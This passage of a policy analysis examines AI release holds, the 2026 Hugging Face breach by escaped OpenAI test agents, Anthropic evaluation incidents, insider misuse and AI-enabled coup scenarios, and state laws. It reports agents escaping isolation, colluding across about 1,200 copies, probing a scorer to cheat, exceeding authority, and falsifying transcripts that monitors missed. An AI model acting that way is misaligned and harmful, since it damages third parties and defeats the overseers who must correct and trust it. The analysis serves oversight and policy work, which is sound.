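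One provision of the order encourages the first use by setting up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Anthropic has promised to take part. But people outside the government can't be confident that agencies used their access this way unless they know what the agencies did with it. The order also doesn't specify whether officials should hold a copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second target, or only send requests to the developer's servers.

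### How long a hold can matter

A hold protects the public from a model's abilities only while nobody else offers an equal model without the same restrictions. Call the length of the hold H and the lag until the nearest uncontrolled equal model appears L. Both run from the day on which the developer would otherwise have launched. The exclusive time E is the shorter of the two:

E = min(H, L)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag of open-weight models at about four months in May 2026, which matches the lower end of the UK AI Security Institute's range of four to seven months for cyber tasks. Taking a month as 30 days gives these results:

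| Length of hold | Exclusive time if the lag is 4 months | Exclusive time if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as for GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 13 days |
| 30 days, the order's maximum | 30 days | 30 days |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 90 days | 90 days |
| Indefinite | 120 days | 210 days |

An indefinite hold therefore provides only four to seven times as much exclusive time as a 30-day hold. After that, attackers can use the equally capable model, while the hold still keeps the original from everyone who might use it for defence.

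The lag, L, depends on the ability. If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could already do everything the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, so L was zero for those tasks and the 19-day suspension gained no exclusive time. In that case, the suspension could have protected people only from abilities that the Amazon technique didn't reveal but another bypass might have. That possibility is a reason for caution, but a weaker one than a newly exposed ability would have been.

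The lag of four to seven months is also an estimate for a typical model. A single strong open-weight release could shorten it, and theft of the held model would end exclusive access immediately. Holding a model back could lengthen the lag slightly, because rivals would not have its answers to use for distillation.

Government review has an advantage over a company's own restraint because it can delay rival models too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol is competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Acting alone, Anthropic could therefore count on only about three months before the public had access to a rival of similar strength, although attackers would still have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. If a government can persuade every leading American developer to wait, L no longer depends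 on those rivals and becomes the longer lag of the models the government can't influence.

How much the head start helps depends on who has the model. In the earlier race example, the attacker finished two rounds ahead when both sides had the new model, so defenders need a head start of more than two rounds. Thirty days is enough if a round takes less than 15 days, assuming the attacker starts only at the public launch. Mozilla and the other large Glasswing partners can probably work that fast, but even 210 days would be too short for volunteers facing a backlog of several years.

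The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the partners get access. If the government uses all 30 and open-weight models lag by four months, the partners have at most 90 days before an equal open-weight model appears. They would have had 30 under the draft, which gave the government 90 days. The shorter window was better for defenders as well as for the companies, unless the government had planned to do the partners' work itself. The partners lose no time if officials test the model while the developer is still running its own tests. The order allows this, since a developer can approach the government about a model still in development.

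A sensible hold on release would also end early if an equally capable model became available. The order limits the length of the government's first review but sets no end date for the partner stage, and it doesn't require anyone to check whether the restriction still protects people.

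## The Hugging Face breach: harm from models under test

Developers can keep training and testing a model while its release is on hold. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI was not deciding whether to launch either model at the time.

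### The test and the attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. It ran the models as agents, with each copy using software tools to work through a task on its own. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that only a few staff used and that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both models ran with reduced refusals and without the filters that protect the public version, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do.

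The agents got out of their test environment and reached the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

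Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks these agents discussed were among those 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

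The breach harmed Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, took complete control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud and messaging systems. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. The agents also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on other services.

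Safeguards on public models then hindered Hugging Face's response. The company wanted to use an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The attacking agents had none of these restrictions. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme of less restricted models for security work, though access a week earlier would have helped more.

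### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face discovered the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began an investigation after an alert about unusual activity on its network. On 20 July it connected the two incidents and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. State incident-reporting laws may not have required it to do so, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

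OpenAI therefore learned what its models had done nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems. It had missed earlier chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | GPT-5.6 Sol at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent in training reaching the internet without permission | Unreleased |
| 26 June | Agents under test take administrator control of an internal OpenAI service | Limited preview begins |
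| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | Limited preview |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage and starts repairs | Limited preview |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Limited preview |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Limited preview |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Public since 9 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the breach | Public |

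On all of these dates, OpenAI was training or testing the research model and had no plan to release it, so a launch review would never have been due. GPT-5.6 Sol had been through its launch review, including the government's, two days before the breach began. That review could have made the public version safer, but OpenAI's testers were running a different configuration with the protections removed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compares the breach to a new aircraft on a test flight crashing onto people who weren't passengers.

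This chronology relies mostly on OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, and they say these agents are often unreliable. Still, OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be fairly credible. A company that wanted to look good would probably have left out that staff saw the alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

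### Whether a lock or a government review would have helped

Model locking would not have protected Hugging Face, since encryption doesn't stop a running model from attacking other systems. OpenAI had authorised the test and ran it on its own servers, so an oversight body would not have received a request that it could refuse.

Locking a model's weights would matter more in a worse version of the same accident. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and access to some of its cloud credentials. A model with enough access of this kind might copy its own weights to an outside server, where locked weights would be useless. Transformer describes such copying as one of the accidents that safety researchers at AI companies most want to prevent.

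After the breach, OpenAI encrypted the research model. It shut down the model's family by 23 July, moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using. On 29 July, it found a version it had missed. Since OpenAI holds the key, it can decrypt the model without asking anyone.

A government review under Executive Order 14409 would probably not have caught the problem either. The order's 30 days run back from a planned release to partners, and the research model had no such date. A developer may ask about a model that is still in development, but it would need a reason to, and in early July the leaders handling OpenAI's security incident didn't yet understand that agents were communicating. Agents in OpenAI's research systems were already taking control of an internal service while officials were testing GPT-5.6 for its public launch, and a more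 demanding review of GPT-5.6 would not have examined the research model.

Reviewers can cause the same kind of harm, because they need to run the same kind of test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards against hacking and had deliberately given it internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A government that reviews more models will run more tests like this one.

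### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of cooperating agents and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. Anthropic's experience suggests that much more ordinary tests can go wrong too. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations.

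In each case, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

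Anthropic found these incidents on 23 and 24 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. The earliest of the three had happened in April, roughly three months before. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. All four happened during the kind of test that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so, as at OpenAI, the harm came from testing meant to inform launch decisions.

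The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a company that ran another 10,000 would have about a 35 per cent chance of at least one more break-in. The real risk is uneven, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same badly designed exercise. Checking each exercise before using it would therefore remove much more risk than running fewer tests.

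### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI stopped the launch because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

This protected the public from the model, which is the purpose of a launch decision. But OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, from which it trains finished versions, for further training. That makes sense if the fault lies in the later stages of training, and discarding the base model would waste a great deal of money. However, OpenAI will then keep training and testing models closely related to one that exceeds its authority, and the Hugging Face breach happened at that stage.

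Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's assurance that GPT-6 Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's technical report, a model from the same family, with different later training, was among those that gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A launch review of Astra would not have covered that model, because OpenAI didn't intend to release it.

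### The case that better isolation is enough

Many security specialists would describe all of this as a failure to isolate dangerous tests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar precautions, such as isolating whatever executes code, giving each account as little access as possible and watching how credentials are used. On this view, companies need better test environments, and new rules about releasing models would not address the problem.

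Anthropic's incidents fit this reading well. In July, Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. The internet connection was open, so reaching the internet didn't require defeating a barrier. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic has nevertheless withdrawn part of its first explanation, saying that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. To test those beliefs, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about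 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour in real systems, but the results are hard to explain as an innocent mistake about whether the internet was real.

The OpenAI case is harder to explain as a lapse, because the test environment was isolated and the models broke out through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired the environment after the outage on 4 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found another way out. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the models' behaviour was as much to blame as the security around them.

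Monitoring might have prevented the breach even though the barriers failed. OpenAI already used software to check the models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in the ExploitGym tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Monitoring also had the smallest drawback of the missing protections because, unlike a filter that blocks attacks, a monitor that only alerts people doesn't affect a model's test score.

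That estimate probably makes the monitors look more effective than they are, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident. There is also evidence that models can mislead monitors. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they raised no alarm because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

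The containment argument is therefore right that the remedy is better isolation and live monitoring, which would have prevented or shortened all of these incidents when a stricter launch review would not have prevented any. But it would be too optimistic to conclude that a company can fix its test environment once and then rely on it. People outside the company also cannot check its work, and Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A rule could require isolation, monitoring and someone with the authority to stop a run, but it would have to apply to testing rather than release.

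One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the breach "a major warning shot" and fears it could be the last warning. That fear is speculative, but the agents pursued a narrow goal and left a long written record of their plans. An employee who deliberately directed such agents at a target might leave much less evidence.

### Pauses in training and testing

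Both companies responded by stopping some of their work, well before any model was due for launch.

| Developer | What it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ExploitGym tests, from 20 July | Still disabled in the August report |
| OpenAI | Training and use of the research model and models derived from it, from 25 July | Only case by case, under new restrictions |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | After two weeks |
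| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic | All hacking tests, from 23 July | After it added live monitoring and its outside testers adopted new practices |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Mostly after several weeks |

These pauses come at the right time, because a model that isn't running can't attack anyone, whether or not its developer plans to release it. However, the two-week pause that Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* didn't cover the model that did most of the damage, and OpenAI had to shut that model down separately.

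The companies also used the time to change their procedures. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task can be solved before giving it to a model, to state which systems are off limits, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. OpenAI staff who receive the most severe type of alert must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who responded on 27 June might have had to stop the test two weeks before the breach. OpenAI also kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

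On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan, the model described earlier got around its network isolation during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.

The companies themselves decided to pause and resume. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it was delaying Astra, and nobody outside the company had to approve the restart. Companies can also easily withdraw such restraint. As Axios points out, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, five months before it found the break-ins.

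A more lasting change is that OpenAI can now block internal use of a model after evaluating its behaviour, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. This applies even to models the company never plans to sell, so it closes part of the gap left by launch reviews. The safeguard depends on the evaluation being good enough, and Anthropic admits that its own pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that of Mythos 5. The evaluation also comes too late to prevent trouble like OpenAI's earliest, in May, when agents first reached the internet while the company was still training them.

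## Misuse by a developer's own staff and leaders

Someone inside a developer could deliberately order a model to carry out an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI ordered. The order could come from an employee acting alone or a group of the company's leaders, and a state could act through either.

| Actor | What the actor can reach | Which release control stands in the way |
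|---|---|---|
| An employee acting alone | The models, code and tools that the job requires, and often more | None against use inside the company. A lock would stop a working copy from leaving, and a launch review might detect tampering |
| Leaders acting together | Every version of every model, and the settings for permissions and logs | None while the model stays inside, and they run the company's own launch review |
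| A state acting through the company | Whatever its recruit, or the leaders it can compel, can reach | None against use inside the company. The developer's home government also runs any official review |

### An employee acting alone

Stix and colleagues note that a company can give an unreleased model to its whole workforce (possibly including contractors), to chosen teams, or to a handful of people such as the chief executive and board. Anyone with access could use the model to do harm. An employee who works on training could also tamper with the data or the tests to plant a backdoor, a behaviour hidden from the company. The backdoor might carry over from each model to the next, producing a line of models that act in that employee's interests.

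In October 2026, US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a software engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2025, with intercepting oral communications. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports the following allegations from the criminal complaint. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Footage from September showed Alfozan near the room about six times, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him coming in and checking behind the television.

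A court filing described in The Indian Express alleges that he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff. He allegedly searched for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and tried to find out which executives were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. The complaint also alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

An employee arranging a business trip might ask similar questions, so a filter for dangerous requests would have been unlikely to block them. No release control applied, because OpenAI intended the tool for its own staff. Prosecutors could cite the questions, so some record of them evidently survived, but nothing in the public account suggests that they raised an alarm at the time. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

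Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. At first, prosecutors presented the case as a possible threat to national security. AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports their claim that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project. Prosecutors said Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, "or both". According to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, his lawyers answered, among other things, that the electronic devices investigators found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box, and that he was about to start parental leave and become a US citizen.

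By November, the espionage theory had weakened. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The judge who had refused bail in October ordered his release on a $1 million bond. At that hearing, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and that his computer contained trade-secret material. An engineer may have such material for ordinary work, so this doesn't contradict the earlier statement. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

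### Changing a model after its launch

An insider can also alter a model that has already passed its launch review. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began mentioning violence against white South Africans when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each user's request. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said whoever made the change had got around its review process. The company promised to publish the prompts, add checks that employees couldn't bypass and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

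xAI didn't name the person, so outsiders can't tell whether this was an employee acting alone. Stix and colleagues mention an earlier instruction, which an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed, telling Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

Changing a system prompt takes minutes and requires no new training, so a launch review can't guarantee how a model will behave a week later. Users noticed the May change quickly because Grok's answers were public and had nothing to do with their questions. A subtler change to an internal model would be much harder to notice. For example, an employee with free control of the prompt could instruct the model to always act in the employee's interest.

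### How leaders might seize power

Leaders can do everything an employee can, and they can also authorize their own actions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) and *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argue that the leaders of an AI company could eventually use its models to take power from a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* also considers heads of state and military commanders.

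Both works start from the fact that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this need for cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. They could build secretly loyal models that would pass security tests and later act for their makers. Or they could keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

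Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model. The group might plan from the start to use it for their own ends, or might gradually begin to do so. Ordinary corporate abuse needs intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, whereas this group could use the model to write propaganda, identify people's psychological weaknesses and plan complex schemes. Leaders could also gain power without planning to if a government came to depend on their models for critical decisions.

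There is no known confirmed case of company leaders seizing power this way. Some premises of the argument have much more evidence than others.

| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace the people whose cooperation leaders need | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, work that once needed skilled hackers | That AI could replace most of a company, a ministry or an army |
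| A few people have exclusive access to the best model | Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model behind most of that attack | That such a model would stay far ahead of all others for long |
| Outsiders can't see how they use it | OpenAI itself learned of the attack nine days after it began | That a plot on this scale would stay secret |
| The advantage is enough to overpower a state | None | The whole premise |

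There is much stronger evidence that AI can do people's work than that it can make their consent unnecessary. AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in 2024, for example, but engineers still reviewed and accepted it, and an engineer who reviews code can object to it. Stix and colleagues expect AI to write code faster than people can check it. If companies then drop the human review, they will also remove one of the chances for someone to refuse.

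Developers already normally have exclusive access to their new models for a limited time. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its launch. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is an AI far beyond human ability, would probably keep every earlier system to itself. The small-group scenario also requires leaders to keep models from their own staff, and these examples don't show that happening.

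Secrecy is also plausible because a company that made fast progress through better algorithms would not need to build new data centres, which are one of the signs outsiders now look for. But AI companies have been poor at keeping secrets. Employees talk to reporters, and in 2023 an outsider took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages.

Whether a developer's staff or leaders could overpower a state depends heavily on how that state adopts AI. Stix and colleagues take several mechanisms for this from Davidson and colleagues, including hacking into automated military systems and exploiting AI systems that follow illegal orders. Neither would achieve much against an army that had not handed important functions to AI. A government can therefore reduce this risk itself, and Davidson and colleagues recommend that it buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

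Release controls have a natural role in only one part of the argument, secret loyalties, because a model with a secret loyalty has to be released outside the company to serve its purpose. A review before launch could look for such loyalties. However, Stix and colleagues caution that a model may still have a tendency that a test fails to find. The company's leaders would also know which tests their model had to pass.

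### Company incentives, whistleblowers, rivals and logs

Developers' need for income makes them less likely to keep their best models to themselves, but it does not rule this out. OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning very large share offerings, and investors would not welcome an expensive model that earned nothing. But a company can sell one version of a model and keep a stronger one. The incentive to sell could also reverse, as Stix and colleagues expect, once a model can do the work of tens of millions of AI researchers. And a few leaders who wanted power might accept a loss that their shareholders would not.

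Whistleblowers are a serious obstacle to any plan that needs many people. If each person who knew of a plot had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 99 per cent with 100 people, 40 per cent with ten and 14 per cent with three. Legal protection could make each person more willing to speak, but even if each had a 20 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report from three people would be only 49 per cent. Whistleblowing as a safeguard therefore depends on leaders still needing a large staff, and capable models would reduce that need.

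A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. In 2023, OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and shared it with some board members. Some staff who gave OpenAI's leaders similar warnings felt that the company put speed first. A warning about the leaders themselves would need to go to someone they don't control.

Rival companies are probably the best protection at present against misuse by a developer's own staff and leaders. Anthropic, for example, had only about three months before the public could use a rival model to Mythos Preview. But if AI speeds up AI research, a three-month lag will mean a larger gap in ability than it does today. Rivals also can't respond to misuse that they don't know about.

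Logs can reveal misuse by an employee, as the allegations against Alfozan suggest. They are much less useful against leaders, who can decide what the company records, who reads the records and when to delete them. A leader could also avoid monitoring by describing their use of a model as a test. OpenAI left its monitoring software off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, though it wasn't trying to hide anything.

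### A state acting through the company

A foreign state can recruit an employee. The Indian Express reports that in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking thousands of pages of Google's AI secrets to benefit China. According to the US Department of Justice, he said in an application to a talent programme that his own company's product would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Launch reviews do not cover documents like the ones he took.

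A recruit like this has only an employee's access, so restricting that access works just as well whoever is paying. Motive affects how hard the recruit will try and how much help he or she gets, but it may be hard to establish, as the shifting account of Alfozan's motives shows.

The developer's home government can also put pressure on the company's leaders. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted who could use two Anthropic models, which led the company to disable them within hours. A government would need different legal powers to demand an unrestricted model for surveillance or political repression, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill might agree without a legal order. Stix and colleagues also say companies could merge with government projects or come under partial state control, in which case the leaders and the state would be the same actor.

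Government review does nothing to prevent this kind of misuse and may make it easier, because it gives officials early access to models. A lock with keys held in several countries would prevent one government from moving the model to its own computers, but not from having the developer run it on the government's behalf. The remaining protection is that others might refuse, including the company's leaders, its engineers and the courts.

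### How a long hold can widen the gap

Release controls keep a model from outsiders but leave insiders with access. Holding a model back to give defenders a head start over attackers therefore also gives the company's leaders one over everyone else.

A calculation by Stix and colleagues helps to estimate how much a hold could matter. They assume that AI algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, so that a company can reach the same performance with a third of the training compute. If efficiency starts at A₀ and grows by a factor of k each year, then after t years it is

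A(t) = A₀ × kᵗ

At today's pace, k is 3. Stix and colleagues suppose that a company uses its internal model to speed up research and raises k to 9. The company then makes a normal year's progress in six months, since 9^0.5 = 3. This doubles the rate of progress, though they describe it as tripling. Tripling the rate would require k = 27, and a normal year's progress would then take four months.

If a company withholds a model for H years while its research continues, and that research makes its algorithms k times as efficient each year, its newest algorithms will be k^H times as efficient as those in the withheld model when the public gets access to it.

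| Length of hold | k = 3 | k = 9 | k = 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.09 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 9 | 27 |

A 30-day hold adds little to leaders' advantage over the public, even at the fastest pace, but a year-long hold could add a great deal. The figures measure efficiency, which isn't the same as capability or political power. They also exclude the head start leaders would have without a hold, which exists because training and testing take time.

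A hold can reduce secrecy even as it prolongs exclusive access. If officials and independent testers examine the model, more people know what it can do, and a government might notice that a company has moved far ahead. If partners also get the model, the company's leaders are no longer the only people who can use it. A short hold with outside testers may therefore reduce the risk from leaders, while an indefinite hold would increase it if the company kept using the model without telling anyone how.

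Applying the hold to every developer would widen the gap between those few companies and the rest of society. It wouldn't necessarily help one company pull ahead of its rivals, because each would still have its own internal models. If one government ran the process, it might also be the only outsider that knew what the companies had.

The most direct remedy would be to restrict internal use while the model's release is on hold. Staff could test the model and fix its faults but could not use it to run the company or develop its successor. This would remove much of the advantage that leaders gain from a delay and give the company a reason to finish the review quickly. It would also slow useful work, including safety research, and somebody would have to distinguish testing from use.

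### Use logs, two-person approval and outside auditors

Stix and colleagues propose several layers of protection for internal models. Companies would give staff different levels of access according to need, and might require security clearance. A board would oversee decisions about internal use, and a separate team would enforce the rules through monitoring and human review. Before staff began using a model, the company would tell cleared employees and relevant government agencies what the model could do and what safeguards it had.

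Limiting access to a model helps against a lone employee but can increase the risk of misuse by leaders. Some of RAND's experts would trust only a few dozen people with the weights. If only those people knew how the company used its best model, few would be left to report misuse. Companies could avoid this by letting more people inspect the records of the model's use than can run it. A safety researcher who couldn't use an unrestricted version could then still see that an executive had used it for 10,000 hours.

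Those records would need a copy that the company's leaders can't change or delete. An outside auditor could hold it in encrypted form and check it for gaps. This would protect business secrets better than sending every request to a regulator, but someone would still have to read enough of the requests to recognise misuse.

Two-person approval would require a second employee to agree before anyone changed a system prompt, removed a safeguard or started a large job with an unrestricted model. If one employee in 1,000 were malicious, about one in a million independently chosen pairs would consist of two malicious employees. Software has to enforce the rule, because whoever changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around an existing review. Two-person approval would do little against leaders who choose both approvers, so the second approval for the most powerful models should come from someone those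 leaders can't dismiss.

A model could also refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including its developers. Helpful-only versions would not refuse, so companies would have to guard them especially closely. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set rules against such misuse, enforce them technically and audit models for secret loyalties. They also recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups. This would prevent any single group from having exclusive access, but it would give thieves more places to attack.

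Outside auditors can help only if they see the evidence directly. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could still remove non-public information from the investigators' report. An auditor looking for misuse by leaders would need regular access, the right to interview staff privately and a contract that those leaders couldn't end. If the auditor reported only to the company's home government, the audit wouldn't protect against misuse by that government, so the findings would also need to go to a court, a legislature or another independent body.

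## Laws and commitments that reach models before release

From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other American state does. California, New York and the European Union also have laws that cover some of what a developer does with a model before release. These laws mostly require developers to write down their precautions and report on them. None requires an official's approval before a company's own staff start using a model.

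### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning after the main run. A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts a training run of that size, so the law can apply well before the company decides whether to release the model. The law's duties on internal use apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

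A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. It must also explain how the developer reviews those risks before it launches a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements before passing it.

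California's SB 53 requires a covered company to follow its own safety framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The company still writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore did not prevent Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to soften its promise to pause training.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has nearly the same requirements. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

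New York is stricter than California about reporting. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that sets out the amended act, gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. To depart from the three-month schedule, a developer needs the agreement of the state office that receives its summaries, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The New York office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. However, the act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

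Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### Misuse and theft that the definitions miss

The state laws cover less internal misuse than they first appear to. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

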